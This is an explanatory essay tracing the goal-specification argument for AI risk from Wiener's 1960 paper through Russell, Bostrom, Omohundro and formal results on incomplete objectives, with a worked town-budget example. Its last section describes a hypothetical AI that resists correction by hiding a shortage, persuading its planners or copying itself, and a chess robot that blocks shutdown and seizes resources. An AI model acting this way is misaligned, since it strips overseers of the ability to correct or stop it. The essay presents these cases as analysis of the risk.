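# The difficulty of specifying goals as the first explanation of AI danger, and why it led to funding research

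## What does it mean to say that the danger lies in the goal and not in the people?

Researchers on AI risk study how artificial intelligence could do serious harm, in the worst case human extinction, and how people could prevent it. The first explanation they worked out in any detail was that a powerful machine could do great damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given, because nobody knew how to state the right one. Various writers made this argument from 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early version, until about 2016. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got what he asked for. People persuaded by the argument mostly funded research and seldom campaigned to regulate the companies building AI.

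A car's route planner shows the idea on a small scale. The driver enters an address, and the program compares the possible routes and picks the one with the shortest expected travel time. Such a program is an optimizer, a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some measure, called its objective. The route planner's objective is early arrival, so every minute saved raises the score.

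Suppose the passenger is a child who gets carsick, and the fastest route, by two minutes, is a mountain road with forty bends. The program picks the mountain road, and it is working correctly. But the driver wanted a quick journey that the child could bear. Goal specification means putting what people want into a form that a machine can pursue, and here it failed because the goal included speed but left out the child's comfort.

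The obvious fix is to add an "avoid winding roads" option, which would work for this trip. But the driver also cares about having fuel left on arrival, staying off farm tracks after rain, and many other things that nobody thinks to list until a route conflicts with them. Those gaps seldom show when the planner can choose only among main roads, but they will when it can use every track in the country. With a navigation app, the result is an unpleasant afternoon, and the driver can always turn round. The early writers on AI risk had in mind an optimizer with vastly more options, which people might be unable to stop.

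### Four places to put the danger

The difficulty of specifying goals is only one explanation of why AI might be dangerous. In films, the danger is usually a machine that acquires a will of its own and rebels. Others worry about misuse, where the machine works well but someone uses it to do harm, such as an official who tracks dissidents or a thief who empties bank accounts. Another explanation is racing, where competition between developers rewards speed over safety. Every firm might prefer another year of testing, but each releases early because it expects its rivals to.

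To separate goal specification from misuse and racing, we can ask whether the danger would remain if the builder were careful and well-meaning, had no rivals, and let nobody else near the machine. Good intentions and sole access would rule out misuse, the absence of rivals would rule out a race, and care would rule out ordinary negligence, such as skipping a test or ignoring a warning. Any remaining danger would come from an intrinsic difficulty that good conduct alone does not remove. For example, the route planner's programmers may have been conscientious and had all the time they needed, and the child would still have gone over the mountain.

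The question doesn't distinguish as well between goal specification and the hostile machine, since a machine that spontaneously came to hate people would threaten a careful builder too. But the hostile-machine explanation requires an extra assumption, that the machine acquires a new motive. In the goal-specification explanation, the harm follows from the objective the machine started with.

The test depends on what "careful" means. If a careful builder refuses to switch on a powerful machine until the problem of goals is solved, then no danger remains and the test is useless. It works only if a careful builder takes every known precaution and then switches the machine on. The danger therefore still depends on a human decision, because an unsolved problem hurts nobody until someone builds the machine anyway. A builder with rivals has less time to wait for a solution.

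Passing the careful-builder test does not settle how much people's conduct matters. If a bridge stands on ground that no engineer understands, an honest contractor with a generous budget may lose it, but a dishonest one in a hurry is more likely to. Similarly, someone who accepts that goal specification is intrinsically difficult can consistently believe that corporate haste accounts for most of the practical risk. "The danger lies in the goal and not in the people" claims both that the difficulty would survive good conduct and that conduct deserves less attention, and the test does not support the second claim.

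People still disagree about the source of the danger. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzes the reasoning on both sides of three AI debates, traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to different accounts of cause and different forecasts about emergence and control. One side treats AI as an artifact whose makers can anticipate and control its behavior, while the other treats it as a process whose capabilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee. Goal specification fits neither description neatly, because the builders choose the objective but cannot foresee which actions will score highest on it.

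The same analysis gives a reason to separate the causal question from questions of value. Research and critical tests can narrow a disagreement about causes, while a disagreement about values needs translation or negotiation. Whether good conduct by its builders is enough to make a machine safe is, at least in principle, a question about causes, because researchers can build small optimizers with great care and see what goes wrong.

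### From diagnosis to remedy

Saying where a danger comes from is a separate step from saying what to do about it, and sociologists who study social movements have names for both. Diagnostic framing is a movement's account of what is wrong and of what or who is to blame, and prognostic framing is its account of what should be done. David Snow and Robert Benford set out the pair in 1988, together with "motivational framing", the call to join in, and reviewed later research in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000). On her course page *Soc 924*, Pamela Oliver traces the scheme to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson and remarks that later scholars credited Snow and Benford instead.

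The claim that nobody knows how to state the right goal is a diagnosis. Paying mathematicians and computer scientists to find out is one prognosis, or proposed remedy, and forbidding the machine until they have is another. Diagnosis and prognosis are separate in practice as well as in logic. Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*, labeled 6,000 Twitter messages about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights by hand and used models to label the rest of a set of 1.85 million. Movement organizations put far more of their effort into remedies and calls to action than journalists or ordinary users did.

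Benford and Snow report that diagnoses and remedies tend to correspond, and that naming a cause "tends to constrain" the solutions that seem reasonable. They base this on three earlier studies and say it remains an empirical question, so the support is modest. The same tendency might apply to AI. If the problem is misuse, controls on who may operate the machines look sensible. If the problem is racing, the natural remedy is a rule that binds all the competitors at once. To someone who blames goal specification, several popular remedies look irrelevant. Punishing bad actors will not help a good actor who cannot state the goal, and neither will handing the project to a more virtuous company or making sure that the right country gets there first. That actor lacks knowledge, and research is the usual way to get it.

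However, people's view of where the danger lies only loosely determines which remedy they favor. Someone who believes that nobody can yet specify a safe goal has strong reason to want a legal ban on building the machine, enforced with inspectors and penalties. Members of a movement can also agree on a problem and still pursue different remedies. In the American campaign against the death penalty, an example Benford and Snow take from a 1996 study by Haines, everyone opposed executions, but one wing worked to abolish capital punishment while a wing of litigators tried to save their clients one at a time.

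People who agree about a problem may still disagree about its cause. Peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s all feared the same weapons, but Benford found that they quarreled bitterly over what lay behind the threat. They variously blamed a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, an outdated geopolitical order, and one or both superpowers. A campaigner who blamed the defense industry had reason to protest against different targets than one who blamed runaway technology.

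What a group proposes also depends on its circumstances, which Benford and Snow say include its opponents, the media and the people it hopes to influence. Their example is the Chinese democracy movement of 1989. The students expected the state to brand them counterrevolutionaries, so they kept to reformist proposals and to tactics that drew on traditional ideas of devotion and self-sacrifice. A modest remedy can therefore reflect a group's weak position as much as its theory of the problem. An explanation of why the early writers on AI favored research has to consider both their position and their theory.

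The sociologist William Gamson held that every movement's frame contains an injustice, some wrong that an authority has done. Benford and Snow find little support for a claim that broad and doubt that it fits many religious and self-help movements, but they do find injustice frames in almost all movements for political or economic change. The goal-specification account describes a careful, well-meaning builder who has done nobody an injustice. It therefore lacks something that political campaigns usually have, which may be part of the reason it produced few of them.

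It would be a stretch to call early AI risk a social movement. It had writers, donors and a handful of organizations, and very few followers to mobilize. Four of those organizations matter most:

- The Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, worked on how to give AI reliably good goals and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
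- The Future of Humanity Institute was a research center at the University of Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, ran an early program of grants for AI safety research.
- Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker that has drawn mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it became a leading funder of the field.

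### What kind of cause is a badly stated goal?

Diagnoses differ in how much blame they carry. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorts the stories that people tell about the causes of public problems into intentional, inadvertent, accidental and mechanical. The categories depend on whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended the consequences. The examples below come from a table in Adams (2012), *Individual Interpretation Matters*, which combines Stone's article with her later book.

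| | Consequences intended | Consequences unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful action | Intentional: oppression, a conspiracy that works | Inadvertent: carelessness, unforeseen side effects |
| Unguided action | Mechanical: machines that run as designed and cause harm, brainwashed people | Accidental: the weather and other acts of nature |

In Stone's classification of causes, the story of a machine that pursues the wrong goal is inadvertent, because the builders acted on purpose and got a result they did not want. The machine itself is a mechanical cause within that story. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration, quotes Stone's description of mechanical causes as things without a will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans" to produce certain consequences. That description fits both the route planner and a far more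 powerful optimizer. But Stone's mechanical category is for intended consequences, and nobody intended the carsick child, so the story as a whole does not belong there. Inadvertent causes include carelessness and unforeseen side effects, and the careful-builder test leaves only the side effects.

One of the textbook's examples of an inadvertent cause is a failure of goal specification without a computer. Lawmakers meant the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 to close achievement gaps between American students and give them all a good education, but the goal they specified emphasized bringing every student up to general competency in reading and math. Schools taught to the test, while art, history and music received less attention and funding for gifted programs fell.

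A causal story also influences who gets to fix the problem. In a passage that Adams quotes, Stone writes that such stories can "legitimize and empower particular actors as 'fixers' of the problem". The fixers are prosecutors and regulators if the cause is a wicked company, but if it is an unsolved technical problem, they are the people who might solve it. Several of the writers who traced the danger to the difficulty of specifying goals were also offering to do the research. That is a reason to check the argument for research separately from the argument about goals, though it isn't evidence against the latter, since specialists are often the first to notice a problem in their own field.

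Stories with a culprit may also persuade more people. Adams tested this by giving 778 college students short narratives about a land-use dispute in Montana, some blaming deliberate action and others inadvertent action. The deliberate versions strongly influenced the students' policy preferences, while the inadvertent ones mainly moved students who had initially disagreed with the story's position. One experiment on students about a local land dispute is weak evidence about AI, but the result fits the suspicion that describing a danger without a villain is a poor way to rally people and a reasonable way to start a conversation with skeptics.

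People can change how they categorize a problem even when its underlying mechanism stays the same. *Measles, Media and Memory* (Conis and Hoenicke, 2021) examined 309 articles from five decades of measles coverage in the *Los Angeles Times* and the *San Francisco Chronicle*. When the vaccine arrived in 1963, reporters treated the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they blamed inadvertent human causes, such as parents who did not understand the value of vaccination and officials who did not realize what their budget cuts would do. By the 2010s they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Conis and Hoenicke attribute these shifts partly to the political climate of each period. Knowledge also played a part, because an outbreak looks less like bad luck once a vaccine exists and everyone has heard of it.

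The same could happen to a badly stated goal. It counts as a blameless, inadvertent cause only while its side effects are unforeseen. A builder who has read the warnings and goes ahead has less excuse than one who never heard them.

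## Where did the idea come from before there was a field?

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In 1949 he drafted an essay on the coming age of machines for the *New York Times*, which never ran it. He had already arrived at the central idea, predicting that machines would do what people asked of them "and not what we ought to ask them to do", as quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Ten years later he developed it into a full argument, first in a lecture in Chicago and then in *Science*, as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960).

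### Too fast to correct

Wiener argued against an assumption he thought most people held, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, so people can always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. At each turn it scored the legal moves by adding up numbers for such things as pieces gained and freedom to move, and it chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games and adjusted how much each factor counted, so that its scores corresponded better to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. The programmer had supplied every factor, but he had not foreseen the program's tactics or the weights it would settle on.

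Wiener thought people could probably work out any machine's behavior eventually, but that this might happen long after the machine had finished its task. He compared this to a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall.

Wiener argued that a working off switch may not help people who cannot follow a machine's work at its own speed, because they may not know that they ought to use it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they get no feedback about their body's position.

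He gave two examples of what could then go wrong. If a factory is programmed to make as many bottles as possible, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The other was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice everything else, including national survival.

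Wiener concluded from this that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In Wiener's argument, disaster requires both a somewhat wrong purpose and people who cannot correct it in time. Builders can therefore reduce the danger by stating the purpose better, or by keeping the machine slow enough, or watching it closely enough, to catch mistakes. The owner of the bottle factory can go bankrupt without rivals or bad motives, but only if the mistake goes unnoticed for long enough, and a careful owner would have looked in the warehouse. The argument applies fully only to machines whose results people cannot inspect along the way, and few such machines existed in 1960.

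In the same article, Wiener raised a different worry, which he did not clearly separate from the one about purposes. He wrote that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Clever Greek slaves, he supposed, must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. He thought that as machines improved, the world would move closer to the catastrophe that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted, in which machines rule over people. This worry seems to be more about machines having goals of their own than about people stating goals badly.

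### "A machine is not a genie"

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer whom the checkers program had beaten, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. Any "intentions" it seems to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by rules the programmer also wrote.

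This is a good answer to Butler and to the clever slave. A program that learns to play checkers does not acquire a wish to stop obeying, and Wiener had invited the objection by bringing in tales of magic and revolt. But the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having a will, because the intention "specified in advance" was to make as many bottles as possible, while the owner wanted to make money. Samuel's subsidiary intentions also describe quite well how the harm would happen. Nobody would tell the war machine to sacrifice the country, but it could derive that policy from the definition of victory its programmers gave it, using rules they wrote.

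Samuel's confidence is justified for a device like a thermostat, whose owner cares about little besides the temperature on the dial. It is less justified for a factory, and hardly at all for a war. He and Wiener disagreed about whether a machine adds anything to what people put into it, but a badly stated purpose is dangerous whichever of them was right.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he commented on a more cheerful paper from 1952, in which Wiener had said that the dangers of the machine were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation, and that events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified.

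This was a fair judgment of the computers of 1981, which had done a great deal of good, but it is weaker as a response to Wiener's argument. He had warned about machines too fast for people to correct, and decades of experience with machines that people could correct do not test that warning. For the same reason, it is hard to see what evidence in Wiener's lifetime could have counted against him.

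### The monkey's paw and the broom

Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, and discussed the old tales at greater length. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a lazy boy half remembers a spell and uses it to make a broom fetch water. The broom does the job promptly and well. When the tub overflows, the boy cannot recall the words that stop the broom, and he is close to drowning when his master comes home.

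In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", an old couple acquire a charm that grants three wishes, and the husband asks for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish him back. When something knocks at the door in the night, they use the last wish to send it away, and their son stays dead.

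Wiener concluded that magic grants wishes literally, giving people "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The couple in "The Monkey's Paw" wished for money without specifying that their son must not die for it, so the wish did not protect him. Wiener expected machines that learn to be just as literal.

The Greek legend of King Midas has the same lesson. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and the god Dionysus grants exactly that. The king was thinking of twigs and stones, but the wish also covers his bread and wine, and he begins to starve. In Ovid's telling he repents, and the god lets him wash the gift away in a river, so unlike the old couple, he gets to take his wish back. Stuart Russell later made Midas the usual illustration of the problem.

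The tales describe different failures. The apprentice gets the water he wanted but has no way to stop it. The couple's wish is incomplete from the start, and they learn the consequences only after it is granted. Wiener also tells the story of a fisherman who frees a jinni from a jar, but it hardly fits his moral. The jinni has sworn to kill whoever releases him, so the danger is malice.

Fables are also weak as evidence, because the storyteller picks the ending. Jacobs could have had the £200 come from a forgotten uncle, but he was writing a horror story, so he had the son die. A reader may fairly ask why a machine would grant a wish in a cruel way when there are so many harmless ones. Wiener replied that a machine set to win a game pursues only victory according to the rules. This explains why the machine would not avoid a harmful route, but not why the harmful route would score highest.

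Wiener argued that a bad wish becomes dangerous when people can't correct it along the way. People usually get what they want by feedback, comparing each step with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. They lose that chance if the feedback runs inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. He said he would hate to ride in the first car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take control before it hit a tree. He also doubted that "failsafe" devices were enough. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, but only because he already knows that pumps can explode. A remote danger to the whole human race might go unrecognized until it arrived.

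His remedies were modest, and some of them sound like a research program. He wrote that engineers would have to get used to formulating human purposes. A vague idea of what people want had done little harm only because technology was too weak to carry it out. He called for an independent study of systems that combine people and machines, and he wanted human judgment to remain part of the work. For example, he wanted an expert translator to choose among a translating machine's suggestions, and a doctor to complete the diagnosis that a medical machine begins.

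### Wiener on the people in charge

Wiener was still unforgiving toward the people who built and ordered machines. *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts that he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war. When another scientist later asked him for information about guided missiles, he refused in an open letter to the *Atlantic Monthly*. Wiener (1947) argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act", and that the free exchange of ideas would have to accept some limits. In *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) praised the refusal as honorable but thought it of limited use, since one scientist's silence does not slow a missile program much if his colleagues keep talking. Fenwick added that Wiener knew this himself.

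Wiener also looked for allies in the labor unions. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948) reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he called the moral position of the new science's founders "not very comfortable". He found union officials absorbed in disputes over wages and conditions and unprepared for larger questions about the future of labor. In his *Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he warned the head of the American auto workers' union that automatic factories would put huge numbers of people out of work. He had turned down a corporation that wanted his advice on building the controls. He suggested that the union could either take a stake in the machines and keep the profits for labor or try to suppress the technology, and said he would support either course. The two men corresponded until 1952, according to the archive record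 for the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009).

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener called the people he distrusted "gadget worshipers". They admired machines for being fast, accurate and obedient, and he found them under both capitalism and communism. He suspected they also wanted to escape responsibility for terrible decisions by passing them to a device that people cannot fully understand but presume to be objective. He compared this to castaways drawing lots to decide which of them to eat, and to the blank cartridges that let each member of a firing squad hope he did not fire a fatal shot. He predicted that the official who starts the next atomic war would soothe his conscience in the same way.

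Self-interest could also lead people to state a goal badly. Generals would lose their purpose if everyone accepted that nuclear war was pure self-destruction, and missile companies would lose an ideal market, in which every product is used only once. So Wiener expected that many people, when the time came to program the war game, would ask for the £200 and forget to mention that the son should survive, an omission that would be partly convenient for them.

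In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, a month before he died, Norbert Wiener said the danger was "intellectual laziness". People who left their decisions to machines out of "laziness or cowardice" would have themselves to blame, and if machines took over, he said, it would be suicide and not murder. He thought that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build computers, but he did not conclude that people had to use everything they could build. Nations had held back before, he said, and a country that makes a new weapon does not have to use it immediately.

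### A docile machine, or none

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, took the next step. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

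Wiener had worried that people would notice a mistake too late. Good's argument made that worry more serious, because after an intelligence explosion the machines would be far more capable than anyone trying to correct them. He put his condition for safety, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, into a single clause and did not explain how to meet it. The condition is also slightly circular, because people can trust the machine's answer only if it is already docile. If Wiener was right that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, docility would be especially hard to achieve in such a capable machine.

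Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. The writer James Barrat quotes the autobiographical note in which Good said this in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite lesson from similar forecasts. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which means building devices at the scale of molecules. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, so one mistake or attack could spread without limit. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and large installations, these technologies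 might need little more than knowledge, which would let small groups or even individuals cause mass destruction. He also feared that robots would displace humans.

Badly stated goals play almost no part in Joy's account. He thought some kinds of knowledge were themselves dangerous, so more research could make things worse. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or limiting both the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The Singularity Institute answered that research on safe AI was the better course.

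Joy pointed to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as evidence that nations can give up a technology. He conceded that checking compliance would be harder this time, because private companies were doing most of the work and inspections would conflict with their wish to keep secrets. He therefore also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He cited Hans Bethe, a physicist who helped build the atomic bomb and who, fifty years after Hiroshima, asked scientists everywhere to stop working on weapons of mass destruction.

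## How does an optimizer turn a small omission into a disaster?

In November 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in one sentence why a harmful way of granting a wish would score highest, which Wiener had not done.

If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell was writing in an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by another computer scientist, Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier argued that the fear of machines taking over resembled a religion and distracted people from practical dangers. A cheap killer drone, he argued, would be just as deadly with a teenager in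 charge of it as with a program. Russell was concerned about machines that make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness", according to the extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

The variables go to extremes because they compete for the same resources. If a variable doesn't count in the objective but uses money or land, the system can raise its score by moving that money or land to something that does count. Every transfer raises the score, so the score is highest when nothing is left to transfer. Russell's "often" is needed because some variables don't compete for resources. For example, choosing the fastest route doesn't affect the color of the car.

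### A town without water

Suppose a town has $12 million to divide among roads (x), schools (y) and clean water (z), each measured in millions of dollars. The townspeople's true welfare is ln x + ln y + ln z, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises more slowly as a budget grows, and it falls without limit as a budget approaches zero. An extra million does the most good where the budget is smallest, and no amount of spending on roads can make up for having no water. Welfare is highest when each gets $4 million.

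The planners ask a program to maximize ln x + ln y, leaving out water because the taps have always worked. A weak search that tries only small changes to an even split might stop at the second row of this table, while stronger searches reach the third and fourth rows.

| Roads, schools, water ($ million) | Objective (ln x + ln y) | True welfare (ln x + ln y + ln z) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
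| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |

Most of the damage comes from the last small improvements in the score. Between the third row and the fourth, the objective rises by 0.03 while welfare falls by 2.27. When only $200,000 is left for water, moving another dollar to roads does about thirty times as much harm as good. The objective can never exceed 3.58, but welfare has no lower limit.

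Nobody in this town is malicious or in a hurry, and the program runs without error. The planners weren't careless in any ordinary sense, since conscientious people easily overlook something that has never caused trouble. Adding water to the objective would save this town, but a real town has more variables than anyone knows how to list.

The same program might also look like a success at first. If the town had started with $2 million each for roads and schools and $8 million for water, its welfare would have been 3.47. A program that shifted the money gradually would have raised welfare to 4.16 before lowering it, and its objective would have gone up the whole time.

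This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) describes a version for machines that learn from rewards, in which optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true objective past some critical point makes performance on the true objective worse. This happened in a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions, so the effect does not depend on a convenient choice of logarithms.

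### When the harm is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective must end badly. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that people value, and people's utility U is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and having more of any attribute uses up some of the available room. Each attribute also has a minimum.
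- The machine's objective is continuous, depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as the constraint allows, or rises without limit.

Their first theorem holds that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. This need not be terrible, because the minimum might be tolerable.

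Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which optimizing any incomplete objective leads to disaster. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states of the world that are at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If this condition holds, maximizing any incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to any chosen level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result does not depend on how the machine searches. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete objective that a machine can maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

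Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends content to its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, and the designers put only revenue and the quality of engagement into the objective. As the system optimizes this objective, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happens with every other pair of attributes.

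The town also shows how the guarantee can fail. If a law reserves $2 million for water, the program has to stop at the second row, where welfare is 3.91. If welfare were simply x + y + z, spending nothing on water would be as good as an even split, because each dollar taken from water would do as much good elsewhere. And if the program had to leave the water budget at $4 million, every gain in its score would be a real gain for the town. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of the last point but concede that it is hard to make a machine leave alone a large set of things that nobody has identified.

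People can also keep changing the objective as they see what happens, like a bottle-factory owner who visits the warehouse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works for a while if the machine wastes nothing, the objective always covers the attributes people care about most at that moment, and the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine might be wasteful, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The method also works only if the machine doesn't interfere when people try to change its objective.

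Russell (2022) says in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The theorem suggests that this claim is too strong, because the omitted thing must also compete with what the objective measures, losing it must be able to cause great harm, and people must fail to step in. These conditions seem likely enough to hold for a machine with very wide powers, but they aren't guaranteed.

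### How weak a machine, and how small a mistake?

One way to prevent the disaster is to use a weaker optimizer. The program that stopped at the second row did little harm, and Karwowski derives a rule for stopping a machine's training early that provably avoids the fall in true performance. This is a good solution for many ordinary machines. But to choose a stopping point, the builders need some idea of how wrong the objective might be, and the planners didn't know that anything was missing. Each stronger program they bought would also give them a higher score, and so a reason to buy the next one.

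Another objection is that a slightly wrong goal need not be dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a machine that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The town example partly supports him. If the objective counts water at half its true weight instead of leaving it out, the best-scoring plan gives it $2.4 million, and welfare is 4.01, close to the maximum. At a tenth of its true weight, water gets about $570,000 and welfare drops to 2.93. Welfare falls without limit only when the weight is zero. So "small omission" is slightly misleading, because leaving out one item of three is a short edit to the formula but a large error about what people value.

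However, small errors aren't always harmless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a machine that can pass through an intermediate state on the way to its real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the machine must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the builders mistakenly give the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward. The machine now gets the highest average reward by staying in the intermediate state forever, like a man who enjoys saving for a house so much that he never buys one. Nothing is missing from the objective and the error is modest, but the machine never does what its builders wanted. The effect of a mistake therefore depends on the choices available to the machine as well as on the mistake's size.

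### Would a cleverer machine know better?

A machine clever enough to find the fourth row would probably also realize that people need water, but *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why that might not help. Its orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could apply that skill to curing diseases or to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Knowing that the townspeople need water would improve the budget program's predictions of what they will do, but it would not change which budgets score highest.

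Some philosophers believe that there are objective moral truths, and that anyone who fully grasps them will want to act on them. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) includes moral realism, the belief in such truths, among four challenges to the framework. Bostrom answers that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty a full grasp of morality requires. People also argue that cleverer humans tend to be kinder, so cleverer machines will be too. Russell replies in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that there is very little evidence for the claim about humans, and that we could infer nothing about machines from it anyway.

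The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and a possible mind may be very unlikely. Bostrom notes that it does not show how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal, though he suspects the goal of calculating digits of pi would be easier to install than that of human welfare. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. That would make bizarre goals less likely, but it doesn't help the town, whose program has exactly the goal its builders gave it.

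### From a bad budget to a machine that resists correction

So far, the planners can still turn the program off when the taps run dry. Suppose they notice low water pressure at the second row and prepare to add water to the objective. The corrected program would go back to an even split, which scores only 2.77 by the old objective. If nobody interferes, the old program can get close to 3.58. The correction would therefore lower the score by about 0.8, as measured by the old objective.

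An ordinary budget program can do nothing about this, because it chooses only among budgets. But a machine with a wider choice of actions might be able to hide the shortage, talk the planners out of the change or copy itself to another computer. If it could predict the effects of those actions, it would find that some score higher than letting the planners go ahead, so it could resist them without any fear of death or wish for freedom.

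The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because then it would play no more chess. It will protect its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. It will also try to get more computers and energy to help it play better, regardless of whom it hurts. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) recounts that some adults in his audiences stood up and angrily objected to this logic, though his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily.

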